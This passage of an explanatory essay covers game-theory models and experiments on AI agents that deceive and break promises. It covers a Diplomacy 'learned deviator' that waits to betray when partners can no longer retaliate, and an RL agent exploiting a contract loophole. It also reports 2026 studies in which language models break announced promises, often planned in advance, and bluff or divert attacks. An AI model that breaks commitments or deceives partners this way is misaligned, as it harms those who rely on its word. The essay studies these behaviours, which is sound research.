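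In the data deal, *g* is 1. If level 2 lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.3 and deceives cooperators 40 per cent of the time, its ratio is 0.75. A deceiver at level 2 then averages 2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, so honest agents don't survive. If better detection reduces its success to 20 per cent, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the deceiver averages only 1.9. Cooperation is then stable, provided that no higher level has a ratio below 1. Making one method of deception unprofitable is therefore useless if another remains profitable.

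The theorem also assumes that agents can punish each other, which requires an action that keeps the other agent's payoff below the efficient one whatever the other agent does. In the data deal this action is withholding, which leaves the other agent with a payoff of at most 1. Cooperators use it against newcomers that try to cheat but fail to disguise their preferences.

If the gain from cheating exceeds the effective cost of deception, no stable population exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates, and periods when agents with different levels coexist and cooperation breaks down. This resembles the cycle of handshakes and imitators.

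Some games with tied outcomes allow deceivers and their victims to coexist permanently. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, suppose that being at level 2 reduces an agent's payoff by 1 but lets it deceive level 1 agents every time. A population can be stable with nearly everyone at level 2. These agents mostly meet each other, so they break even in the game and rarely get to use the ability that lowers their payoff. Giving up the ability wouldn't help, because the few agents at level 1 lose almost every game.

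### How far the theorem reaches

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on agents reading each other perfectly whenever deception fails. Heller and Mohlin also find that if agents sometimes learn nothing about each other even when neither is deceiving, cooperation in this game is never stable, however much effort deception takes.

A likely reason is that the cooperators in their main proof withhold from any partner that isn't certain to send, which stops newcomers from cheating even occasionally. But they would also withhold from a partner they couldn't read, since it might be one of the newcomers. A more lenient agent would let occasional cheating through. The illustration with *m* avoids this problem because it allows only two types, so no newcomer can appear that cheats rarely enough to get away with it.

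Other assumptions put honest agents at a greater disadvantage than they would normally face. A deceiver can make its victim believe anything, and the victim never learns from similar stories it has heard before. Heller and Mohlin expect their stable populations to survive weaker forms of deception too. They also assume that agents are as good at avoiding being deceived as they are at deceiving others, which they admit is a simplification.

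The guarantee of efficiency disappears if agents can have preferences that depend on whom they are dealing with. If some cognitive level is easy to reach and agents at that level are hard to deceive, almost any outcome can then be stable, including inefficient ones. Software could easily have such preferences, for example by treating agents from one developer differently from the rest.

In practice, an agent is more likely to see a partner's record than its preferences. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied agents that see limited information about a partner's past behavior. They found that defection is stable however much agents can observe, but cooperation is stable only in some kinds of Prisoner's Dilemma. Records help little where everyone withholds, because an agent has to send to build a good record, and it gets 0 instead of 1 each time it sends.

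### Commitments that agents pay to arrange

The gain from cheating can be reduced as well as the chance of getting away with it. In the example where level 2 had a ratio of 0.75, a contract that fines an agent an average of 0.5 for withholding while its partner sends would reduce *g* from 1 to 0.5, and deception would no longer be worthwhile.

Compensation also lowers the tipping point. If a deceived cooperator recovers *r* on average from the deceiver, cooperators need a share above *m*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.2, recovering 0.5 halves the required share from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If they recover more than 1, cooperators do better than deceivers even when they are rare, however good the disguise is.

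But someone has to set up the contract. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have studied commitments that one agent pays to arrange before the game, where a party that accepts and then defects owes compensation. *Words are not Wind* (2023), part of the same research, adds reputation to public joint commitments. In its simulations, high levels of cooperation evolved in almost all cases where the benefit of receiving cooperation exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. In the data deal, receiving a copy is worth 2 and sending one costs 1, so the arrangement would have to cost less than 1.

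The simulations also include "fakers", strategies that take advantage of the system. As fakers became more common, overall cooperation seemed to fall, even though the number of naive cooperators also rose. When agents misperceived what others had done 5 per cent of the time, cooperation fell considerably if the benefits far exceeded the costs. The paper attributes this decline to the spread of defecting strategies.

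Honest agents can also cause trouble by leaving others to bear the cost of arranging contracts. Suppose a contract costs the proposer 0.2 to arrange and makes both parties send. When an agent that accepts contracts but never proposes them meets a proposer, it gets 2 and the proposer gets 1.8. Two agents that only accept never sign a contract, so each gets 1. If two proposers split the cost when they meet, both types earn the same when 89 per cent of agents are proposers. Research cited in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) calls agents that only accept "agreement-accepting free-riders".

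### A contract only when in doubt

Judging intentions and arranging contracts address the same problem, and an agent can do both. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview by Han, cites models of each and work on combining them. In the combined approach, an agent first estimates its partner's intentions and proposes a commitment only if it isn't sure of them.

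The data deal illustrates why this might be better than either remedy alone. Suppose again that A pays 0.2 for a contract that ensures both agents send, so A gets 1.8. If A instead sends without a contract and its partner sends with probability *p*, A gets 2*p* on average. A should therefore skip the contract only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that its partner will send.

Now suppose 60 per cent of partners look reliable. Of these, 98 per cent would send without a contract, and half of the others would. A never exploits anyone, and it gets 1 if it declines to deal.

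| A's policy | A's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Deal only with partners that look reliable, without contracts | 1.58 |
| Sign a contract with everyone | 1.80 |
| Trust partners that look reliable and sign contracts with the rest | 1.90 |

A loses a lot by relying on judgement alone, because it turns away 40 per cent of its partners. Adding judgement to contracts gains it only 0.1, because it no longer has to pay for some of the contracts.

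The combined policy is also vulnerable to deception. Only partners that look unreliable have to sign a contract, so deceivers benefit from learning to look reliable. If this leaves fewer than 90 per cent of reliable-looking partners honest, A does better by signing contracts with everyone. Judging intentions saves A money, but A has to keep testing whether its judgement still works.

If a contract costs more than 1, A does better by declining the deal than by signing, and judging intentions is the only remedy left. A separate contract for each deal could easily cost that much for agents that trade data worth a few cents at a time.

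### When people design the agents

These models describe types that spread gradually because they earn more, whereas developers design AI agents and can change a large share of them at once. If *m* is 0.2, cooperators need more than 25 per cent of the population, and a developer whose model runs 30 per cent of all agents could reach that with a single update. But if someone published a better disguise that raised *m* to 0.4, the share needed would immediately rise to 67 per cent, and those cooperators would earn less than the deceivers.

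The models also test a population against small groups of newcomers, which is a reasonable way to model mutation. But a designer could study the agents already in the market, find the easiest way to fool them, and release thousands of copies of a deceptive agent on the first day.

Agents may not meet at random either. Heller and Mohlin assume random meetings because cooperation evolves more easily when similar types are more likely to meet. A platform that lets agents choose their partners could help cooperators in this way if they could recognise each other. Copies of one model could recognise each other by exchanging a secret key, though a deceiver could use a stolen key just as well.

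Another open question is how much an AI agent must give up to be able to deceive. In Heller and Mohlin's model, honesty survives only if agents give up enough to gain this ability. But a developer may train an agent to understand what people want so that it can write, plan and negotiate well, and the same ability might make it good at deceiving. The agent would then give up almost nothing extra to be able to deceive, so penalties or better detection would have to make up the difference. No population model can determine how large that difference is.

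It is also unclear which payoffs determine whether an AI agent spreads. An owner might keep a deceptive agent because it closes good deals, or drop an honest one because a competitor's is cheaper to run. Researchers have started to evolve populations of language models under selection, so they can at least choose the selection rule and observe what it produces.

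## Experiments with trained agents: Diplomacy and reinforcement learning

Agents in a population model either always deceive or always keep their word. Trained agents are harder to predict because they can keep an agreement in one situation and break it in another. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran some of the first controlled tests of contracts between trained agents. Most newer experiments use general-purpose language models, which can negotiate in ordinary language without being trained on a particular game and are closer to the agents that firms now deploy. The older experiments are still useful because researchers knew the exact rule each agent followed in keeping or breaking contracts, and could run tens of thousands of games.

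### Contracts in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player wins by holding more than half of the provinces marked as supply centres. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Agreements aren't binding, so the negotiations are cheap talk.

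Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, started with agents from the AI company DeepMind that could play but not communicate. They had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. One neural network suggested moves and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers added a procedure for negotiating without training these networks further.

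A contract in the study restricts the moves each party may make on the next turn. For example, it might forbid Red to move its unit from the Ruhr to Burgundy and require Green to move its unit from Brest to Gascony. A party breaks the contract if it makes a move outside its permitted set.

The agents negotiated in one of two ways. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is peace, under which neither moves against the other's units or supply centres or helps anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it. Each agent simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract, and proposes peace if that improves its own chance of winning.

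Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every move that both parties will make in the next turn. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received. Two players have an agreement only if they choose the same contract. If a player offers terms that favor itself too heavily, the other player will probably choose a contract with someone else.

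To find terms that both sides might choose, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. In the data deal, each agent gets 1 without an agreement. If both send, each gains another 1, and the product is 1. If B always sends and A sends only 60 per cent of the time, A gains 1.4 and B gains 0.2, so the product is 0.28 and the rule favours the equal exchange.

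In Diplomacy, a player's gain from a contract is the increase in its chance of winning. A player has at least 10²¹ possible combinations of moves per turn, so the agents compare only a sample of possible contracts. They also estimate what each party could get by dealing with someone else, because a player with a good alternative needs better terms to accept.

In the first experiment, all contracts were binding, so agents could not break them. Negotiators using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and those using Mutual Proposal won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators because each had more possible partners.

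### Agents that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. They tested two kinds of these deviators, both of which sign contracts the same way the honest negotiators do.

After signing a contract, a simple deviator acts as if there were no agreement. It chooses whatever move looks best, without taking into account that the other party will probably comply.

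A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will comply and looks for the best response. If Germany has agreed to move its army out of Munich, for example, a conditional deviator playing France expects to find Munich empty. It compares its best move overall with the best move the contract allows, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain by doing so.

Both simple and conditional deviators won more often than agents that kept their contracts. According to the paper's introduction, deviators that use "simple algorithms" have an advantage of almost three to one. In the detailed results, however, the conditional deviators have the largest advantage, winning two or three times as often as the honest agents, and the paper describes the simple deviators' advantage only as significant.

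The honest agents in this comparison were easy to exploit. They had been designed for binding contracts, so they assumed that every partner would comply and, unlike most human players, didn't change their behaviour after a breach.

### Shunning and sanctioning

The researchers next tested two kinds of agent that respond to a breach. Both negotiate normally and keep their own contracts, so they keep the full benefits of cooperating with honest partners. If a player breaks a contract with them, "binary negotiators" refuse to make another agreement with that player for the rest of the game. "Sanctioning agents" try to make that player lose.

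| Opponents of the conditional deviators | Response to a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline negotiators | None | Deviators win two or three times as often |
| Binary negotiators | No more contracts with the deviator | Deviators have a much smaller advantage, or none |
| Sanctioning agents | Play to reduce the deviator's chance of winning | Deviators win much less often if sanctioning agents outnumber them |

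Before a breach, a sanctioning agent chooses the move that gives it the best chance of winning. Afterwards, for each move, it subtracts the deviator's chance of winning from its own, and it chooses the move with the highest result. Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 30 per cent, while another would give them 17 and 15 per cent. The first move scores −10 and the second scores 2, so the agent chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 15.

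Shunning is weaker because it only takes away the deviator's future contracts with the victim. The deviator keeps what it gained from the breach and can still make agreements with players it hasn't yet betrayed.

### A deviator that waits

Conditional deviators are poor at exploiting agents that retaliate, because they break a contract for even a slight gain and so usually provoke punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a "learned deviator" that is more selective about when it breaks a contract.

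The learned deviator keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. Retaliation is a small threat if all the deviator's contract partners are weak. It also matters less if one partner is far ahead of the remaining players, because that partner would probably be trying to stop the deviator anyway. Once both conditions hold, the agent starts behaving like a conditional deviator.

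The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one learned deviator and six sanctioning agents. The best deviators had these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
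| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator's advantage is tiny. If every game had a single winner, 1.7 per cent more wins would mean that the deviator won about 14.5 per cent of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3 per cent. The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited until its opponents were too weak to retaliate, so those wins don't show how much the breach helped.

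The timing fits the theory of repeated deals, because the victims had only about 20 turns left to punish the deviator. Kramár and colleagues note that human Diplomacy players sometimes also keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

### Why sanctioning can break down

An agent that sanctions deviators loses nothing as long as nobody breaks a contract. When someone does, the victim has to make moves that are worse for itself to hurt the deviator. In the example above, the victim loses 3 percentage points and the deviator loses 15, so the other five players gain 18 between them without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else punish the deviator.

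An agent that kept learning might discover this and stop sanctioning. If enough agents stopped, breaking contracts would become profitable again, and the remaining sanctioning agents would have more deviators to punish. Agents might also start breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. The agents in the main experiments kept sanctioning because the researchers had fixed that part of their behaviour.

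Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that these incentives can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that agents may need to meet again in later games, or have reputations that others can check. In a series of games, a player that betrayed someone at the end of one game would face the victim in the next.

### Could the victims have seen it coming?

None of these defences requires an agent to judge what its partner intends. Sanctioning agents trust every player until it breaks a contract with them. Their response to a breach was enough to make a deviator that was optimised against them keep almost all its contracts. This supports the view that agents can cooperate without knowing each other's intentions if breaking a contract has consequences.

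But Diplomacy makes breaches unusually easy to punish. The contracts cover only moves on the board, which every player sees at the end of the turn. An agent therefore can't disguise a breach the way a seller might disguise a scrambled file, and honest agents don't face false accusations. A deviator also can't leave the game and return under another name.

The learned deviator behaved exactly like an honest agent until its first breach, so its partners couldn't have predicted that breach from its past conduct. A partner that knew its thresholds could have used the same neural networks to estimate when a breach would become worthwhile, and refused to sign a contract for that turn. The researchers didn't test such a partner. It would have gained little against this deviator, whose advantage was under 2 per cent, but a deviator that considered more than two features of the game might do more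 damage.

It also matters which kind of intention a partner knows. A conditional deviator signs first and decides whether to comply later, when it chooses its move. Asking which move it planned at signing might therefore reveal nothing, even if it answered honestly. A partner would have to know its rule, which is to break any contract when that looks profitable.

### Cicero: messages tied to plans

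The agents in the contract study could communicate only through formal proposals, whereas Cicero, a system Meta presented in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

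Cicero has a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far. It then gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The language model writes a message that fits those moves. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there.

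To train this link, the researchers had to label millions of messages from human games with the moves each message implied. Players' actual moves were an unreliable guide because people lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained a separate model to infer the implied moves. They trained it only on situations in which a lie detector had classified the players as truthful.

During play, Cicero bases its messages on the move it currently intends to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximises its honesty and its ability to coordinate, but risks telling a player that Cicero is about to attack them. They added filters to remove messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would damage Cicero's position, so Cicero can stay silent about an attack. Experts rated 93 per cent of unfiltered messages as consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent when the language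 model was given the board but not the intended moves.

Cicero's messages are linked to its current plan, but they don't commit it to that plan. It recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version. If it promises to support France and then gets a better offer from Germany, it can break the promise without having lied when it made it. France loses as much as it would have if the promise had been a lie.

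Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later tested Cicero in 24 games, each with two to four human players who knew they would face a machine. Cicero won 20 of the games. The human players recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They also marked their own lies and any messages from others that they thought were lies. A program compared what each player had said with the moves that player then made.

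The program found broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. These numbers are rough, because in a check only about half of the messages the program flagged contained a broken commitment. The comparison also assumes that the program was equally accurate for Cicero and for people.

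People nevertheless thought that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable. The human players marked 45 of their own messages to one another as lies, and the recipients identified only five.

People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, about 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, Cicero might have avoided some of these lies if it had been as ready to retaliate as the sanctioning agents.

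Cicero was honest but not a very effective partner. When a suggestion conflicted with their original plans, players adopted it 10.9 per cent of the time if it came from Cicero and 21.1 per cent of the time if it came from another person. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran games between seven copies of Cicero and let three of them communicate. The best form of communication gave a copy about 0.2 extra supply centres, which was too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of an average country added 2.8.

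DeepMind's negotiators gained far more from their binding contracts. This may be because nothing obliged the copies of Cicero to do what they had said, although the agents and the measures of success also differed. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered cooperation.

### Contracts that change an agent's reward

Binding contracts in the Diplomacy study remove the moves that would break them. Another approach leaves every action available but changes what an agent earns by taking it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) is an earlier version of the paper by Christoffersen and colleagues that opens with the penalty of 1.5 used in the data deal. Changing rewards in this way also applies to games with many steps, in which the agents learn by trial and error.

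A contract in this work transfers reward from one agent to another whenever a specified condition occurs. The agents agree to it voluntarily before they play, and the simulation makes the transfers automatically. The transfers change each agent's incentives without changing the total reward.

Suppose three agents pick apples in an orchard where a tree stops producing once it has been stripped. An agent that picks a tree's last apple gains 1 but destroys future apples worth 2.4, or 0.8 for each agent. The picker gains 0.2 overall and the group loses 1.4. If a contract makes the picker pay 0.25 to each of the others, the picker loses 0.3 overall, so it does better by leaving the apple.

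The contract may also make it easier for agents to learn not to strip trees. The damage from stripping a tree appears gradually, so an agent may not connect the later shortage with its own action. The contract imposes part of the loss immediately. No agent has to model what the others intend, because each learns from the rewards it receives.

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) tested such contracts in single-move games and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They found that the contracts reduced the conflict between each agent's interests and the group's, but that an agent may reject a good contract early in training. It can judge a contract only by how everyone behaves under it, and at that stage no agent has learned how to behave under any contract.

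Their training method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent to pursue several goals whose relative importance can change. A contract similarly changes which actions are rewarded. An agent that has trained under many different contracts is better able to judge a new one.

Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents observe everything relevant. It guarantees the highest possible total reward only in equilibrium, which learning agents may never reach. The theorem also requires a record of who broke the contract, which is easy to supply in a simulation because the computer tracks every action.

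In a real orchard, the enforcer might notice that an apple was missing but not know who took it. Charging all three agents would achieve nothing, since the payments go to the same three agents and cancel out. Charging only the first agent would deter it from picking the last apple but reward the other two for doing so.

Haupt and colleagues extend part of the theory to cases in which agents observe only some of what happens. They show that in these cases a wider choice of contracts leads to higher total reward, though not necessarily the highest possible. But each new kind of contract also gives the agents more to explore while they learn, so a designer has to balance the benefit of better terms against the difficulty of finding them.

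In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) automate part of that search. Their method uses the results of earlier contracts to choose which to test next, with the aim of finding terms that are feasible and effective. In simulated social dilemmas, it efficiently found contracts that improved coordination and the agents' combined reward.

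Even a well-chosen contract covers only the conditions written into it. If the orchard contract charges for taking the last apple on a tree but the tree needs two apples to recover, an agent can take the second-to-last apple without paying. An agent can learn this deception without planning it or understanding the contract's purpose, by trying the action once, receiving the reward and repeating the action.

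## Experiments with language models: promises that nothing enforces

In 2026, after the Diplomacy studies, researchers tested whether general-purpose language models keep promises that nothing enforces. The theory of cheap talk predicts that selfish agents will keep their word when it benefits them and break it in games like the data deal.

### Promises assigned by the experimenters

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models in six well-known games for groups of three to five.

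| Game | What each agent earns |
|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Enjoyment of its dish (10 if expensive, 5 if cheap) minus an equal share of the bill (8 or 2 per dish) |
| Public Goods | Whatever it keeps of 5 tokens, plus an equal share of all contributions multiplied by 1.5 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Its catch of 0 to 5 fish, or nothing if the group catches more than 3 fish per agent |
| Weakest Link | 3 times the group's lowest effort, minus 2 times its own effort (0 to 5) |
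| Volunteer's Dilemma | 0 if it volunteers, 1 if only others do, −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | 0 at home, 10 at the bar if fewer than half the agents go, −5 if more do |

The researchers told the model in a prompt what it and the other agents had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private. The other agents existed only in the prompt, so the researchers could cover every combination of announcements. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

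On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

If the experimenters assign every possible announcement equally often, an agent that ignores its own announcement breaks half its promises in games with two options and five sixths in games with six. Over the six games, that averages 66.7 per cent, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. The overall average of 56.6 per cent is lower, which suggests that announcements had some influence on what the models did, but not much.

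The researchers sorted broken promises by who gained or lost, assuming that everyone else kept their word.

| Class | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Example | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | Announces 2 fish when two others announce 8 in total, then catches 1, which saves the lake | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | Announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one | 38.4% |
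| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better | Announces 2 fish in the first example and catches none | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better | Announces 2 fish when two others announce 6 in total, then catches 5, which destroys the lake | 19.3% |

Many of the broken promises were therefore harmless or even helpful. But when defecting was the dominant choice, as it is in the data deal, some models broke promises selfishly at a higher rate than the average. In the Diner's Dilemma, five of the nine models broke every promise to order the cheap dish.

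The label "win-win" can also mislead. Breaking a promise to volunteer counts as win-win as long as another agent has promised to volunteer too. If every agent breaks its promise on that basis, nobody volunteers and each agent gets −5.

Every agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise its own payout. The results therefore show how models behave under those instructions, which a firm might well give its purchasing agent, but are weaker evidence of how models behave without them.

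### Did the models notice?

Each model also gave a brief reason for its choice. GPT-5.1 read the reasons for 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware the model seemed to be that it was breaking its promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that when models broke promises, they mostly seemed to be pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving.

Their counts support this less firmly than it sounds. In 54 per cent of cases, the explanation either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. But this share was above half for only four of the nine models, and ranged from 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano. It exceeds half for every model only if it also includes explanations that acknowledge the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering", which the researchers' own scale classes as implicit awareness. Since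 the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, a model may also have considered its promise without mentioning it.

### Whose promise was it?

A more serious weakness is that the experimenters assigned these promises instead of letting the models make their own. Some were promises no sensible agent would make, such as a promise to catch 2 fish, which would destroy the lake.

Shi and colleagues reply that assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities to deviate and separated the decision to break a promise from the decision to make one. They add that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too.

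The first point is a good reason for the design, but the second is doubtful. In Vanberg's experiment, people were much less likely to honour a promise somebody else had made than their own. A language model might show the same difference, and the only way to find out is to let it write its own promises.

### Promises the agents made themselves

In July, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions privately. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next round's prompt included these ratings.

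The table shows how often agents broke their promises when all five ran the same model. The numbers in brackets are the share of broken promises that the agents had already planned to break.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
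| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model was reliably honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its promises in the Weakest Link game and 61.9 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. So even an agent that knows which model its partner runs has to consider the game to judge how far to trust a promise.

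GPT-5.2 and Claude were most honest in the Weakest Link game, as the theory predicts. Like the Stag Hunt, this game rewards an agent for matching the others' effort, so an agent that expects others to believe its promise has a reason to keep it. The Claude agents all made the maximum effort in every round and earned 5 each, the highest possible payoff. The GPT-5.2 agents were fairly honest but averaged only 0.62, apparently because they mostly promised little effort.

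Across all the games and models, the July agents had planned about four fifths of their broken promises in advance. They had to write down both what they would do and what they would announce, so any difference between the two was explicit from the start. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the April finding that models often broke promises without mentioning it.

### What changed over ten rounds

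In several games, the agents broke fewer promises after the first round. In Public Goods, Claude broke every promise in the first round, 17 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the last, while GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises fell from 97 to 5 per cent. In the Weakest Link game, the rate fell from 57 to 11 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 72 to 10 per cent for Llama.

More honesty didn't always mean more cooperation. By the end of Public Goods, the GPT-5.2 agents had mostly stopped promising to contribute and were earning about 5 each, which is what they get if nobody contributes. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's rate of broken promises dropped from 100 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, but the agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time throughout. In other games, Claude's growing honesty came with higher payoffs. Its average payoff in Public Goods rose from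 5 to about 6.1, where 7.5 is possible if everyone contributes everything. In the Tragedy of the Commons, its rate of broken promises fell from 95 to 41 per cent and its average payoff rose from 0 to about 1.3.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 broke more of its promises in later rounds, rising from 10 per cent in the first round to about a third from the fourth round on. In the same game, nearly all the Llama agents first announced that they would volunteer, but none of them did, so every agent got −5. Each of these broken promises would have counted as win-win in the April study, because the other agents had promised to volunteer.

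### Diners who order the opposite of what they announce

The Diner's Dilemma produced the strangest result. In this game, five diners split the bill equally, and each orders either a cheap dish or an expensive one. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill. The diner pays only a fifth of that extra 6, or 1.2, so it gains 3.8 whatever the others order, while each of the other four loses 1.2. The only equilibrium is for all five to order the expensive dish, which gives each 10 − 8 = 2. If all five ordered the cheap dish, each would get 5 − 2 = 3.

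The GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their promises in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99.

False announcements and cooperation can therefore coexist. Trust doesn't explain why the Llama agents cooperated, since their average trust rating was 1.07 out of 5. It is also unclear whether they deceived anyone, in the sense of creating a false belief for their own benefit. A diner gains nothing when others wrongly expect it to order the expensive dish, because the others' best choice stays the same.

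The April results suggest a simpler explanation. Llama 3.3, an earlier model from the same family, ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 scenarios, including every one in which it was assigned to announce the expensive dish. Llama models may just tend to order the cheap dish in this game, whatever anyone announces. That tendency produces good results among copies of the same model but lets others exploit them.

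### When different models meet

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent ran a different model from the other four and announced first:

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Average payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
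| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, didn't help the single Llama agent. Its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

The researchers believe that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway.

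Other results from the same experiment make this doubtful. In groups of only Llama agents, everyone announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they weren't copying each other's announcements. A single Llama agent among GPT-5.2 agents also rated them below 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness, so it probably didn't believe what they announced. A tendency to order the cheap dish would explain both results. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more on average, which neither explanation predicts.

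Whatever the cause, the gaps show that an agent's results can depend heavily on which models its partners run. Claude and GPT-5.2 did equally well together because both defected by ordering the expensive dish. At first both announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they were announcing their orders truthfully. Their trust ratings rose to about 4 because the ratings measured whether partners did what they said, but each still earned only 2.

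The size of the gap also depends on the game. In Public Goods, it was never more than 0.45. Developers have released newer models since these experiments, and those models may not keep the same promises or produce the same gaps.

### Threats, diversions and broken promises of peace

Agents may announce threats as well as offers to cooperate. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, June 2026) studied both in a game for 20 agents, all running GPT-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked neighbours to seize their industry, and drew on a shared biosphere. If it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could regenerate the biosphere.

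Before each turn, an agent could declare whether it would attack and, if so, whom. The share of false declarations was 44 per cent when the prompt gave no permission to lie and 65 per cent when it said that lying was allowed.

Most false declarations were bluffs, where the agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, where it named one target and attacked another. Diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations when the prompt allowed lying. Promising peace and then attacking accounted for about 0.4 to 2 per cent.

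That low figure doesn't show that promises of peace were reliable. It is a share of all declarations, so if agents rarely promised peace, they might have broken a large share of those promises. The researchers also counted every change of plan as a lie. An agent might sincerely declare an attack, then call it off when its target builds a larger army. Since the researchers compared only declarations and actions, they couldn't separate such cases from deliberate bluffs.

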